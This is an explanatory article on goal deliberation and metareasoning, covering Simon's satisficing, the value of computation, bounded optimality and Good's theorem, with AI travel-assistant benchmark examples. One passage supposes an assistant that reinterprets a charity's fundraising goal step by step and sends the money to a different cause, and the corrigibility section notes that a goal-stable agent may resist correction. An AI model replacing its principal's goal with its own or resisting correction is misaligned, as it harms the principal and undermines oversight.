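# How much an agent should deliberate about its goals before acting on them

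## What does it mean to deliberate about a goal, and why limit it?

Goal deliberation is thinking about what one's goals are, what they mean, how they rank against each other, or whether to keep them. Planning, by contrast, is thinking about how to reach a goal one already has. Any agent, whether a person, an organisation or a computer program, has limited time and effort to divide between the two. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have long studied how much an agent should think before it acts, mostly with planning in mind. The question is harder for goals, because an agent usually uses its goals to judge whether its thinking was worthwhile.

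A travel assistant asked to book the cheapest flight from New York to Los Angeles can search at once and book the lowest fare, or it can first ask what the traveller wants. Few people who ask for the cheapest flight would accept any airline, any number of stops and any arrival time. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave language models tasks of this kind, with another model playing the traveller. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chose a $280 Southwest flight via Houston in its first reply, before the traveller had stated any preference. The traveller wanted American Airlines, one layover and access to a lounge. The booking system accepted only one choice of flight, so GPT-5.5 could admit its mistake but not correct it. With a neutral traveller, 18 of the 19 models in the main comparison chose the right flight on the same task.

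### Four kinds of thinking about goals

Thinking about goals can mean several activities, which raise different problems. One is choosing subgoals, the intermediate targets that lead to a goal the agent already has. The assistant might decide to list every fare under $400 and then check the baggage fees. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon described chess players doing this. Nobody can trace a game from the middle to the end, so a player looks for a clearly won position some ten moves ahead, and then for a move that leads there. Athenarium's *Rationality, search, and satisfaction* quotes Simon's general advice to "replace abstract, global goals with tangible sub-goals".

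Interpreting an assigned goal is different, because the agent has to work out what someone else meant. People often leave part of what they want unsaid. In the travel requests of *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), for example, a person who wants a direct flight mentions only a tightly packed schedule. Models at the time met all of a user's wishes in only 20% of cases on average. Some wishes do not exist yet when the conversation starts. *AcCoRD* (2026), a test of shopping and travel assistants, gives the example of a traveller who forgets to give dates and will realise that checked luggage matters only on seeing a fare that includes it. The assistant can ask for the dates, but it has to show some options before the traveller can express the wish for luggage. Simon had noticed the same thing about an agent that chooses for itself, which "doesn't know how well it likes cheese until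 it has eaten cheese". An agent therefore has to do some of its interpretation while it works.

An agent has to rank its goals when it cannot fully satisfy them all. Simon's example is a person comparing two jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness of the work and prestige, which have no common unit of measurement. Sometimes another party sets the ranking in advance. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a formal framework for the behaviour of its models, with a "Chain of Command" at its core, a procedure for deciding which instructions apply in a given situation.

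An agent can also question a final goal, one it pursues for its own sake. A lawyer who has lived for professional success may come to ask whether it deserves that place in her life. Lewis and Sarkadi (2023), in *Reflective Artificial Intelligence*, sketched a computer agent that would do something close to this. They distinguish deliberation, which is thinking out decisions, from reflection, which sets the deliberating agent in a wider context. Their agent can ask, "would a different reward function better serve my high-level goals?" (A reward function is the rule that scores a learning program's behaviour.) The agent can judge the answer by its high-level goals, but if it questioned those goals too, it would have no higher ones to judge them by.

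The question of how much to deliberate about goals applies to interpreting goals, ranking them and questioning final goals. Choosing subgoals is planning, and the question applies to it mainly when an agent has committed to a subgoal and must decide whether to reconsider it. The stakes vary a good deal. If an assistant misreads "cheapest", the traveller gets one bad flight and can usually correct the assistant. A mistake about a final goal affects everything the agent does afterwards, including how it judges its later mistakes.

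### Two errors that pull against each other

An agent that thinks too little about its goal may act well on the wrong one. Across the 19 models that Deng and colleagues studied, 18 of the 50 choices made in a first reply were wrong, compared with only 2.0% of the 9,821 choices made later in the conversation. Current models mostly get the booking right once the traveller has spoken. Part of the gap arises because some models choose early more often than others, and GPT-5.5 alone made 19 of the early choices and 11 of the early mistakes. But GPT-5.5 also did worse when it chose early, earning 36.8% of the available credit on its early choices and 94.5% on its later ones. Better searching would not have prevented its early mistakes, because it was looking for the wrong thing.

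The opposite error is to reflect too long, and its plainest cost is time. In *AcCoRD* the models had at most 20 turns of dialogue per task. They worked under two sets of instructions. With one, the model gave a short rationale and acted. With the other, it had to declare before each action whether it should first raise some uncertainty with the user. On the shopping tasks this second set of instructions had two effects on Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model from Meta:

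| Llama 3.1 70B, shopping tasks | Rationale, then action | Uncertainty check first |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72% | 56% |
| Quality of completed purchases (1 = every preference met) | 0.644 | 0.703 |
| Overall score (unfinished tasks count as 0) | 0.464 | 0.394 |

The purchases got better, but the total fell because there were fewer of them. Quality may have improved partly because the model finished only the easier tasks. On the travel tasks, completion fell from 95.7% to 22.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the five models, scored about the same under both sets of instructions. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so we can learn little about today's assistants from these figures, but the trade-off they illustrate is general.

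It is not always clear when waiting is a mistake. In another of Deng and colleagues' tasks, GPT-6 Luna found the right hotel and flight for a trip to Florence but booked neither. The traveller had asked to keep both provisional because details such as duty-free access could not be confirmed from the catalogue. Luna scored zero for the booking, since only recorded choices count, and full marks for respecting the traveller's wishes. It is hard to say Luna deliberated too much without knowing how the delay affected the traveller. On a different trip, Kimi K3 listed a matching flight and rental car with their prices, asked whether to lock them in, and recorded them once the traveller agreed. It earned full marks on both counts after asking only that one question.

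Reflection can also wear down resolve. Suppose someone has decided to stop smoking but reconsiders every time they are offered a cigarette. If they have an independent 5% chance of giving in each time, their chance of holding out through twenty offers is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. They may give in even though their reasons for stopping are as good as when they decided.

An agent can also reason itself into abandoning its original goal. Suppose a charity asks an assistant to raise money for a hospital. The assistant infers that the charity really wants better health, then that clean water would improve health more per dollar, so it sends the money to a water project. Each step is plausible, but the assistant has gone from interpreting the charity's goal to replacing it, and it is hard to say at which step that happened.

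### Terms for goals and for correction

Weighing these errors against each other requires some way to compare uncertain outcomes. The standard one is expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights, and expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable the outcomes are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* uses the example of a gamble with an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20. If utility is simply money, the gamble is worth

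½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5,

which beats the zero that comes from declining it.

An expected utility calculation takes the utilities as given. Simon counted preferences as one of the constraints that in such models are "not themselves the objects of rational calculation". An assistant can use expected utility to pick a flight once it knows what a shorter layover is worth to the traveller. Two further questions are how long it should spend finding that out and whether the traveller is right to care about layovers.

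Final goals differ from instrumental goals, or subgoals, which an agent pursues because they serve something else. For example, a woman might want to fly to Los Angeles to attend her sister's wedding. That goal is instrumental, because she would no longer want to fly there if the family moved the wedding to Boston. Her love for her sister is final, because she would not drop it on learning that it served no further purpose.

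A principal is the person or body an agent acts for. The traveller is the assistant's principal, as a client is a lawyer's. The distinction between final and instrumental goals matters a great deal to principals. One assistant might have booking the lowest fare as its final goal. Another might look for low fares only because its final goal is to do what the traveller wants. The two may behave identically for months. But if the traveller then rules out an airline, the second assistant learns more about how to reach its goal, while the first faces an obstacle to booking the lowest fare.

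Corrigibility is an agent's openness to being corrected, changed or shut down by those responsible for it. A corrigible warehouse robot lets its operator stop it mid-delivery and doesn't hide from the operator or block its off switch. An agent has to be open to correction before the damage becomes permanent. GPT-5.5 readily accepted the traveller's correction, but only after it had made a choice that nobody could undo.

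An agent's goal or trait is reflectively stable if the agent would keep it after examining it, even with the power to change it. A kind person would refuse a pill that removes all concern for others, because they care now about the harm they would do after taking it. Their kindness is therefore reflectively stable. A smoker's craving usually is not, because many smokers would take a pill that removed it. A reflectively stable goal isn't necessarily good, since a cruel person might refuse a pill that gave them concern for others for the same kind of reason. Stability also doesn't guarantee corrigibility, because an agent that would never change its own goal may also resist anyone else who tries to change it.

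### Simon's rule for stopping

No real agent can examine everything that bears on a decision. The statistician Leonard Savage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gave the example of someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory of expected utility, that person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian concluded in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that perfectly rational agents exist only in trivial environments, because selecting an action takes computation and computation takes time.

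Simon responded by proposing a standard of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity an agent actually has. He later named this bounded rationality. His best-known proposal within it is satisficing, in which the agent sets an aspiration level, the least it will accept as good enough, then considers options one at a time and takes the first that reaches that level. The word blends "satisfy" and "suffice", and CIO Wiki's *Satisficing* dates it to 1956, a year after the paper that set out the idea.

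In Simon's example, a homeowner decides that $15,000 is acceptable and sells to the first buyer who offers that much. The owner would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, but Simon pointed out that offers often arrive in sequence, and the owner may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. He also showed that a fully informed owner should set today's acceptable price at the amount the house would be expected to sell for later, if the owner sets every later acceptable price as well as possible. Suppose that the owner must sell by tomorrow and that tomorrow's only offer will be $12,000 or $18,000, with equal probability. Waiting is then worth $15,000 on average, so the owner should accept anything above that today. This calculation requires nearly complete knowledge of future offers. An owner without that knowledge can start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in. Simon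 suggested that, in general, aspirations rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce.

Looking for a good option instead of the best one can greatly reduce deliberation. Simon estimated that eight moves by each side in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ variations. By looking for a good move, he could analyse each of two such positions with fewer than 100 variations.

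Satisficing carries over fairly well to some deliberation about goals. An assistant can stop asking questions once it has found a flight that the traveller accepts. For goals that conflict, Simon proposed a separate threshold for each, so that a job is satisfactory if the salary, the climate and the prestige each reach their own minimum. The agent then doesn't have to decide how many dollars a mild winter is worth. Satisficing does not carry over as well to final goals, because the thresholds depend on what the agent already cares about. Someone who is wondering whether to care about salary at all cannot settle the question by checking that the salary is high enough.

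Even where satisficing applies, the agent needs a sensible aspiration level. Russell and Subramanian objected that Simon's work produced no general method for deciding how a limited agent should be built. In the main alternative, which needs no preset level, the agent estimates how much one more piece of thinking would improve its decision and subtracts the loss from using time and computing resources on it. It stops when the difference, called the value of computation, is no longer positive. Simon doubted that agents generally know that loss well enough to do the subtraction.

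## How is the worth of more thinking calculated?

An agent works out the value of computation by comparing the action it would take if it stopped now with the action it would take after thinking further. A general theory of how to account for the time and effort that thinking takes came about forty years after the first proposal to do so. Much of the work in between concerned board games and emergency medicine, where the drawbacks of delay are easy to see.

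### From Good's idea to a general theory

The statistician I. J. Good distinguished two types of rationality, in work that *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) dates to 1952. An agent with type I rationality obeys the axioms of decision theory no matter how much time or effort its reasoning takes. Type II rationality is "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs", in a 1971 wording quoted by Russell and Subramanian. A type I chess player would look for the best move even if the search took a century, whereas a type II player would pick a good one before running out of time. In 1968 Good proposed using type II rationality to control a chess program's search.

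Other researchers arrived at the same idea from the study of information. Ronald Howard's information value theory dates from 1966, and James Matheson drew on it in 1968 to value computation, according to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012). The same calculation covers both information and computation because either can change a decision. A doctor may choose a different treatment after ordering a blood test, or after working out what the existing results imply, even though the second adds no new facts.

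Eric Horvitz applied the idea to intensive care in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), which describes a program that estimates how likely it is that a patient with breathing trouble has a condition that needs costly treatment. The longer the program runs, the more precise its estimate becomes, but the patient gets worse in the meantime. The net value of the answer therefore rises, peaks and then falls. The program should stop at the peak, even though it could still improve its estimate. The best method also depends on urgency. In Horvitz's example, a slow method that ends up more precise is better while there is some time, but a rough method that gives useful answers early is better once the patient shows critical signs of poor oxygenation. Under severe time pressure, a ready-made rule may be better than both.

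Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, worked out where the peak lies. In one of their models an answer is worth 1 − e^(−kt) after t seconds of thinking, so its worth starts at zero and approaches 1, and each second of delay costs c. The program should stop when another moment of thinking adds exactly as much as it costs. That happens when ke^(−kt) = c, which gives

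t = ln(k/c) / k.

With k = 0.1 and a delay penalty of c = 0.04, the program should think for 9.16 seconds, and the net value is 0.23. If c doubles to 0.08, the best thinking time falls by about three quarters, to 2.23 seconds, and the net value falls to 0.02. If c is 0.1 or more, the program should act at once.

### Valuing a single thought

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the theory its general form in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991) and in a book of the same year, *Do the Right Thing*. Metareasoning is reasoning about which thoughts to have next and when to stop thinking and act. They treated a computation as a kind of action, one that takes time and is useful only through the outward action it leads to. In simplified notation, the value of a computation c is

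V(c) = E[U(a′)] − E[U(a)] − T(c).

Here a is the action the agent prefers now, a′ is the action it will prefer after the computation, and T(c) is the cost of the time. The agent doesn't yet know the computation's result, so it averages over the possible results. *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), a summary of one of the book's chapters, gives the control rule that goes with the formula. The agent runs whichever computation has the highest value and repeats this until none is worth the time it takes. Then it takes the action it prefers at that point.

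Suppose an assistant is choosing between two flights. Flight A is worth 5 to the traveller. Flight B is worth 7 if the fare includes a checked bag and 2 if it doesn't, and the assistant puts the chance of a bag at 0.4. Flight B is therefore worth 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 2 = 4 on average, and the assistant currently prefers A. It could read the airline's fare rules, which would settle the matter. If the fare includes a bag, the assistant will switch to B and gain 2. If not, it will stay with A and gain nothing. The expected benefit of reading the rules is

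0.4 × (7 − 5) + 0.6 × (5 − 5) = 0.8.

If reading them costs 0.5, the net value is 0.3 and the assistant should read them. If it costs 1, the net value is −0.2 and the assistant should book A.

No amount of thinking about the bag can be worth more than 0.8, because reading the rules removes all the uncertainty. Horvitz and colleagues call this ceiling the expected value of perfect computation. Less reliable thinking can be worth much less. Suppose the assistant instead tries to infer the answer from the airline's other fares, and this inference is right 80% of the time. It will indicate a bag with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. B will then look worth about 5.64, so the assistant will switch. The expected benefit is 0.44 × 0.64, or about 0.28, which is about a third of the value of certainty.

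With probability 0.12, the inference misleads the assistant into taking B when there is no bag, which loses 3 compared with A. The expected benefit of 0.28 already includes this loss. By the agent's own probabilities, the expected benefit of a computation, not counting the resources it uses, is never negative, because the agent can keep its current choice if the result gives it no reason to switch.

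The formula assumes that a delay does the same harm whichever action follows it. That is reasonable in timed chess but not always in medicine. In Horvitz and colleagues' main example, a 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has difficulty breathing, and a program has to advise whether to put her on a ventilator. Delay harms her only if she is in respiratory failure, so they made the worth of treating a patient in respiratory failure decline over time, instead of subtracting a fixed amount for every second.

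### Thoughts that cannot change the choice

If flight A were worth 8 instead of 5, reading the fare rules would have no benefit. The assistant would still be just as unsure about the bag, but it would book A whatever it found, so any time or effort spent reading would be wasted. More deliberation is useful only if it could change the agent's choice, even when the agent is very uncertain.

The ventilator case works the same way. Putting a patient on a ventilator needlessly can mean a long hospital stay and a high risk of dying from a complication such as pneumonia, but leaving a failing patient untreated risks cardiac arrest. If the second mistake is one and a half times as bad as the first, the doctor should use the ventilator whenever the probability of respiratory failure is above 1 / (1 + 1.5), or 40%. The program that Horvitz and colleagues tested computes upper and lower bounds on this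 probability and narrows the gap between them as it runs. On a medical network of 37 variables, with the computers of the time, the gap typically halved about every 36 seconds. If the bounds were 50% and 75% after 72 seconds, the program could stop, because the whole range is above 40%. In sample cases, they found that the estimate could cross the threshold for action well before the program finished.

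The worth of thinking about one option also depends on what else is available. Hay and colleagues give an example with three options, in which looking into either of the first two costs 0.2:

| Option | Possible worth | Average |
|---|---|---|
| First | −1.5 or 1.5, equally likely | 0 |
| Second | 0.25 or 1.75, equally likely | 1 |
| Third | a known amount | the same amount |

Suppose the third option is worth 0. The agent now prefers the second, and would still prefer it after learning that it was worth only 0.25. Looking into the first option is more useful, because the agent would switch to it if it turned out to be worth 1.5. But if the third option is worth 1, the agent should look into the second option first, because it can take the second if it turns out to be worth 1.75 and the third otherwise. The first two options are the same in both cases, so an agent cannot give each question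 a fixed importance and work down the list.

### Two shortcuts that stop thought too early

To value its next thought exactly, an agent would have to consider every further thought it might lead to. Russell and Wefald avoided this with two simplifying assumptions. The first, which they called meta-greedy, is that the agent compares only single steps of computation and never plans a series of them. The second, the single-step assumption, is that the agent values each step as if it would have to act right after it.

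These shortcuts go wrong when changing the agent's mind takes more than one thought. For example, a teacher's present job is worth 5 to her. A job in another city would be worth 9 if her partner could find work there and their child could get a school place, and 0 otherwise. Each condition has an independent chance of one half, so the new job is worth 9 × ¼ = 2.25 on average. Looking into either condition takes effort that she values at 0.2. Good news about one condition would raise the new job's expected worth to only 4.5, still less than 5. Each enquiry therefore looks worthless on its own, and a teacher who used both shortcuts would stay in her present job without looking into either condition.

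She would be making a mistake. There is a ¼ chance that both answers are good, and she would then gain 4, so the two enquiries together have an expected benefit of 1. The first enquiry reduces the net value by 0.2. She needs the second only if the first brings good news, so it takes off another 0.1 on average. The net value of starting to ask is therefore 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

Hay and colleagues proved that, if each computation has a fixed cost, the shortcuts can make an agent stop thinking too early, as they do for the teacher, but never too late. They also found that stopping is safe if an agent using the shortcuts would stop now and also in every situation that further thinking could lead to. The teacher's case does not meet this condition. After good news about her partner's work, the shortcuts would lead her to ask the school, since that enquiry would then have an expected benefit of ½ × (9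 − 5) = 2.

Horvitz and colleagues' rule is less vulnerable to the problem, because an agent following it stops only when no amount of further thinking would be worthwhile. A teacher who evaluated the two enquiries together would find a benefit of 1 and a loss of 0.4, and would go ahead with both.

How much the shortcuts matter seems to depend on the problem. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), Russell and Wefald showed that the single-step assumption does not hold in general, but their Othello program, which relied on it, soundly beat a standard search program while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs evaluated positions the same way, so the advantage came from better choices about which positions to examine. The assumption probably does little harm where a single step often changes the preferred move, and more harm where evidence arrives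 in small pieces.

### Thinking as a sequence of decisions

The teacher can find the right answer by working backwards. If the first enquiry brings good news, the second will be worth 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. The chance of good news is ½, so the first enquiry is worth ½ × 1.8 − 0.2 = 0.7, as before. Hay and colleagues generalised this method by treating the whole deliberation as a Markov decision process, the standard model for a sequence of choices in which each choice affects the situation the agent faces next.

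In an ordinary Markov decision process, the states might be positions on a map and the actions might be moves. In a metalevel decision problem, the states are what the agent believes after the computations it has run so far, and the actions are the computations it could run next, plus the option to stop. Every computation costs c. When the agent stops, it receives the expected worth of whichever option then looks best. The value of a policy, meaning a rule that picks the next computation or stops, is

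V = E[worth of the option chosen − cN],

where N is the number of computations the agent runs. An ideal agent follows the policy with the highest V. Only fairly small problems allow an exact solution, so larger ones need approximations or a policy that the agent learns in training.

In this formulation, an ideal agent runs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the utility lost to each computation. If perfect knowledge of the bag is worth 0.8 and each step of thinking reduces utility by 0.1, the assistant should average no more than eight steps.

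The limit applies only on average. Suppose success is worth 1, option A succeeds half the time, and option B succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. Each simulation of B lowers the agent's payoff by 0.001, and perfect knowledge of B would be worth 1/12, or about 0.083. Suppose 84 simulations produce 42 successes and 42 failures. The agent has lost 0.084, more than perfect knowledge was worth, and knows no more about B than when it began. It should still run another simulation, because it can't recover the loss and the next simulation is worth as much as the first was. Such runs are rare, but they mean that the rule "never give up more for a decision than it is worth" is not quite right.

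In other problems, there is a maximum number of simulations worth running. Hay and colleagues proved that if A's success rate is known and B's could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely at the start, an ideal agent runs at most 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, where c is the cost of each one. If c is 0.001, the maximum is 247. Later simulations are worth less here because each one changes the estimate of B's rate by less.

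Hay and colleagues tested several policies on problems with 25 options of unknown success rate. They scored each policy by how far its final choice fell short of the best option, plus a penalty for the simulations it had run. The policy that used Russell and Wefald's shortcuts stopped improving as the penalty per simulation shrank, because it soon reached a point where no single result could change its choice. A "blinkered" policy did significantly better than all the others. Under this policy, the agent considers any number of further simulations, but only of one option at a time, so it has to solve 25 small problems instead of one enormous one.

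They also tried the approach on Go, using a small 9×9 board. They modified Pachi, then a leading Go program, which chose moves by simulating how the game might continue. Its usual method, UCT, picks simulations with a rule designed for gambling machines, where every trial costs real money and a gambler has good reason to avoid a machine that seems to pay badly. But simulating a bad move does no harm in the actual game, so the program can safely check whether the move is as bad as it looks. The rule also doesn't specify when to stop simulating and make a move.

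The modified program chose the first move of each simulation by estimating how much that simulation could improve its decision. When no further simulation seemed worth running, it played and saved the rest of its allowance for later turns. With an allowance of 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of 1,000 games against the original version. Its advantage was greatest at intermediate allowances. When the allowance was too small, stopping early led to poor moves, and when it was very large, the saved simulations added little on later turns. The benefit of stopping at the right time therefore depends partly on having another use for the saved effort.

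### The same calculation for human thinking

Resource-rational analysis applies this theory to people. Thomas Griffiths, Falk Lieder and others developed it to study human bounded rationality as the best use of limited mental resources rather than a failure to be rational. A researcher specifies the decision a person faces, the mental steps available and the time and effort each step takes, then works out the best policy and compares it with what people do. Frederick Callaway, Lieder and Griffiths have done this with metalevel decision problems, in which the states are a person's beliefs and the actions are choices of what to think about next.

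Some apparent errors result from stopping at the right time. Suppose someone hears the number 60 million and then has to guess the population of Chile, which is about 20 million. They start from 60 million and adjust downwards, and each adjustment halves the remaining error. The first removes 20 million of error, the second 10 million and the third only 5 million. If an adjustment is worth the effort only when it removes at least 6 million of error, they should stop after the second, at 30 million. Psychologists call this kind of error anchoring and usually count it as a bias.

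Nobody can observe the effort directly, so a researcher who may assume any amount of effort for an adjustment can make almost any guess look optimal. Predicting how the guess will move when the stakes change is more informative. If accuracy matters twice as much to the same person, the third adjustment becomes worth making and the fourth does not, so the guess should move to 25 million. A researcher who had set the amount of effort from the first guess could not then change that amount to fit the second.

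## Where does that calculation break down?

Estimating the value of further thought also takes effort. In the flight example, the assistant found that reading the fare rules had a net value of 0.3. If working that out had taken effort worth 0.4, the assistant would have done better to book flight A at once. It could first check whether the estimate was worth making, but that check would take effort too. The calculation also assumes that the agent will use its conclusions well and that nobody else reacts to its thinking, and either assumption can fail.

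### Deciding how to decide

Economists ran into this regress when they tried to model people who find it hard to work out the best action. They often assumed that such people choose the best method of deciding, allowing for the effort it takes. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, asked why someone who chooses actions imperfectly would choose methods perfectly. In his example, a person can take $100 or a gamble that pays $200 if a given 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. The person knows these terms but not whether the number is prime. They could try to test it, perhaps after buying a book of algorithms or learning a programming language. But they may be as unsure whether the book would help as they are about the number.

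In *Why Bounded Rationality?*, Conlisk (1996) wrote the regress as a series of problems. P is the original problem, F(P) adds the question of how much effort to spend on P, F(F(P)) adds the question of how much effort to spend on that question, and so on. Savage had suspected in 1954 that treating calculation as one more act to decide on would lead to "fruitless and endless regression". Conlisk saw no reason to expect the series to converge, and his practical advice to economists was to study P and F(P) and ignore the rest.

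That advice is incomplete, because a person who cannot solve P will often find F(P) even harder. Someone who repeatedly faces similar problems might learn how much effort is worthwhile without calculating it. But Conlisk pointed out that this works only if the best amount of effort stays the same from one problem to the next. Such learning probably helps least with final goals, since few people get to practise deciding whether to give up a religion or a profession.

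Lipman showed that the theory can at least be consistent. In his approach, the economist works through the regress so that the person in the model doesn't have to. The economist lists the person's options, their uncertainty about those options, and every way of reducing that uncertainty, then repeats the process, aiming for a list to which another round would add nothing. Going through all the finite levels generally doesn't produce such a list, because a plan might use a calculation from level one, then one from level two, and so on forever, and that plan belongs to no finite level. Lipman therefore continued the construction with transfinite numbers, which extend counting beyond the whole numbers, and proved that a long enough construction always reaches a complete list. The person then picks the option that looks best to them.

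The proof gives no method for building the list, and it takes the person's judgment of how good each option is as given, even if that judgment is mistaken. So economists can assume without contradiction that people choose the method that looks best to them. But the result does not help the person with the 500-digit number decide whether to buy the book.

### Paying for the analysis

A working program has to limit the time it spends deciding how long to plan. Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, describe a Mars rover that must plan while a sandstorm approaches. They proved that finding the best schedule of planning and acting is at most polynomially harder than planning itself, so the extra work does not grow exponentially with the size of the problem. But it still takes much more work than planning alone, and the rover might have to finish its plan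 to find out how long to spend on it. Their program relies on Russell and Wefald's single-step assumption, but it makes a new estimate at every step and can keep planning if that still looks worthwhile.

Horvitz and Breese treated the problem as one of dividing a budget, because an agent can't use the time it spends improving a method to apply that method. Suppose an archivist has an hour and can file one paper a minute. Each minute spent improving the filing system adds 0.05 papers a minute to the archivist's speed. After m minutes of preparation, the number of papers filed by the end of the hour will be

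(1 + 0.05m) × (60 − m).

With no preparation, the archivist files 60 papers. The best split is 20 minutes of preparation and 40 of filing, which gives 80. After 40 minutes of preparation, the archivist works three times as fast as at the start but has only 20 minutes left, and so files 60.

Horvitz and Breese include a constant for the time the analysis takes. If the archivist needs 5 minutes to work out the split, the best total falls to about 70, so the analysis is still worthwhile. If it takes 11 minutes, the total is below 60 and the archivist should have started filing at once. A constant is reasonable when the analysis means applying a simple formula, which takes about the same time for every problem. The agent can then stop the regress at a step that takes too little time to be worth examining.

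Breese and Horvitz tested this kind of control in *Ideal Reformulation of Belief Networks*. Their program searched for better ways to organise a network of probabilities, and repeatedly decided whether to keep searching or solve the version it had. The benefit of the extra control depended on how fast a solution lost value with delay.

### Leaving the optimising to the designer

Russell and Subramanian proposed a different standard, bounded optimality, which applies to an agent's whole program instead of its separate decisions. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that runs on the same machine would do better, on average, in the situations the agent will face. In symbols, the designer looks for the program l that maximises

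V(l, M, E),

where M is the machine, E is the range of situations with their probabilities, and V is the average utility of what happens when l runs on M. Thinking time needs no separate term. If a chess program thinks too long and loses on time, V already includes the loss.

Some program always meets this standard. In Russell and Subramanian's example, a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs. Far fewer play legal chess, and at least one of those has the best expected results under tournament rules. Nobody knows which one, so the standard is easier to define than to apply.

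They were able to find the best program for some simpler tasks, such as sorting mail. A sorting machine reads the address on each letter and jams if it hasn't dealt with that letter before the next one arrives. Suppose its program can use any of three procedures:

| Procedure | Time needed | Worth of its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2 seconds | 0.2 |
| Medium | 5 seconds | 0.5 |
| Slow | 7 seconds | 0.7 |

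If the next letter always arrives after 10 seconds, the designer should choose the slow procedure. But if it is equally likely to arrive at any moment within those 10 seconds, the slow procedure finishes in time for only 30% of letters and is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on average. The medium procedure finishes in time for half of them and is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running the quick procedure first and then the medium one is also worth 0.25.

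The designer does this calculation once, and the sorter then runs the medium procedure on every letter without checking whether 5 seconds is right for that letter. Individual decisions can look wrong in hindsight, because sometimes the quick procedure would have prevented a jam. But checking each decision would take time, and the average would fall unless the checks prevented enough jams to make up for it. A bounded-optimal program therefore checks its own decisions only where doing so raises the average, and designers who required it to justify every decision could rule out the best program.

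The designer's time is limited too, so the regress remains. But a designer can reasonably spend months on a program that will sort millions of letters, because the effort per letter is tiny. The designer also has to know which situations the program will encounter and what counts as success. Russell and Subramanian put the utility function outside the agent, as part of the designer's problem. That works well for sorting mail, but a designer who wants an agent to deliberate about its goals needs a standard for judging the agent's conclusions.

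### Good's theorem on free information

Even without the regress, thinking can do harm. In the value-of-computation formula, the only downside of a thought is the time and other resources it uses. Similarly, Good proved in 1967 that an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by accepting free information before it chooses, and expects to do better if the information could change its choice.

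Neth illustrates the theorem in *Rational Aversion to Information* with two horses, A and B, which seem equally likely to win. A bet on either horse wins $1 or loses $2, so betting now would lose $0.50 on average, which is worse than not betting. But A has a ¾ chance of winning if it rains, and B has a ¾ chance if the sun shines. A racegoer who first hears an accurate weather forecast can bet on the likelier horse and expect to gain $0.25 (¾ × $1 − ¼ × $2).

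For the proof, let f* be the act that looks best now, and let E stand for any of the things the agent might learn. After learning E, the agent picks the act f with the highest expected utility given E. That act is at least as good, given E, as f*, because f* is still available. Averaging over everything the agent might learn gives

Σ p(E) × max EU(f | E) ≥ Σ p(E) × EU(f* | E) = EU(f*).

The left side is the expected utility of learning first, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing now.

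Lipman's model offers a way to extend this to thinking. Someone who hasn't tested the 500-digit number treats "prime" and "not prime" as two possible states of the world, although one of them is logically impossible. Working out the answer is then like receiving information.

The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The information is true and free, and the agent has the same options afterwards.
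- What the agent values does not change.
- Seeking the information does not affect how well any option turns out.
- The agent is certain that it will revise its probabilities correctly, so that its new probabilities after learning E equal its old probabilities given E.
- The agent will then choose the act with the highest expected utility.

### Bias and weak resolve

Neth argues that nobody should be certain of revising their probabilities correctly. A stroke, for example, could damage a person's reasoning. Suppose the racegoer thinks there is a probability q of drawing the wrong conclusion from the forecast and backing the less likely horse, a bet worth ¼ × 1 − ¾ × 2 = −$1.25. The forecast is then worth

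0.25 × (1 − q) − 1.25 × q = 0.25 − 1.5q,

which is negative if q is above 1/6. In that case the racegoer should refuse to hear the forecast, even though it is free and accurate. Neth thinks that reasoning like this can explain why some people refuse medical tests.

Unreliable thinking doesn't always have this effect. The assistant in the flight example gained from an inference that was right only 80% of the time because it allowed for the errors, but a biased agent doesn't do so. An assistant that always reasoned its way to flight B, whatever it found, would give up a flight worth 5 for one worth an average of 4. If it didn't suspect its bias, it would still calculate that it should keep thinking.

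The proof also fails for an agent that expects not to act on its conclusions. Suppose a man plans to drink water at a party, which is worth 5 to him. If he looks over the wines, he can pick out a good glass, worth 6, but he expects that half the time he would finish the bottle, which is worth 1. Looking is therefore worth ½ × 6 + ½ × 1 = 3.5, which is less than 5, so he should stay away from the wine table. He could reason perfectly throughout and still finish the bottle. The proof assumes that the agent will choose the act that is best given E, and neither the racegoer nor the drinker can count on doing that.

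In *The Value of Biased Information*, Das argues that free evidence can do harm even if the agent revises its probabilities correctly. Good's proof treats the possible results as separate cases and assumes that the agent can tell which one it is in, but agents sometimes can't. An engineer may learn the temperature by reading a working gauge, but if the gauge is broken, she doesn't learn that from reading it.

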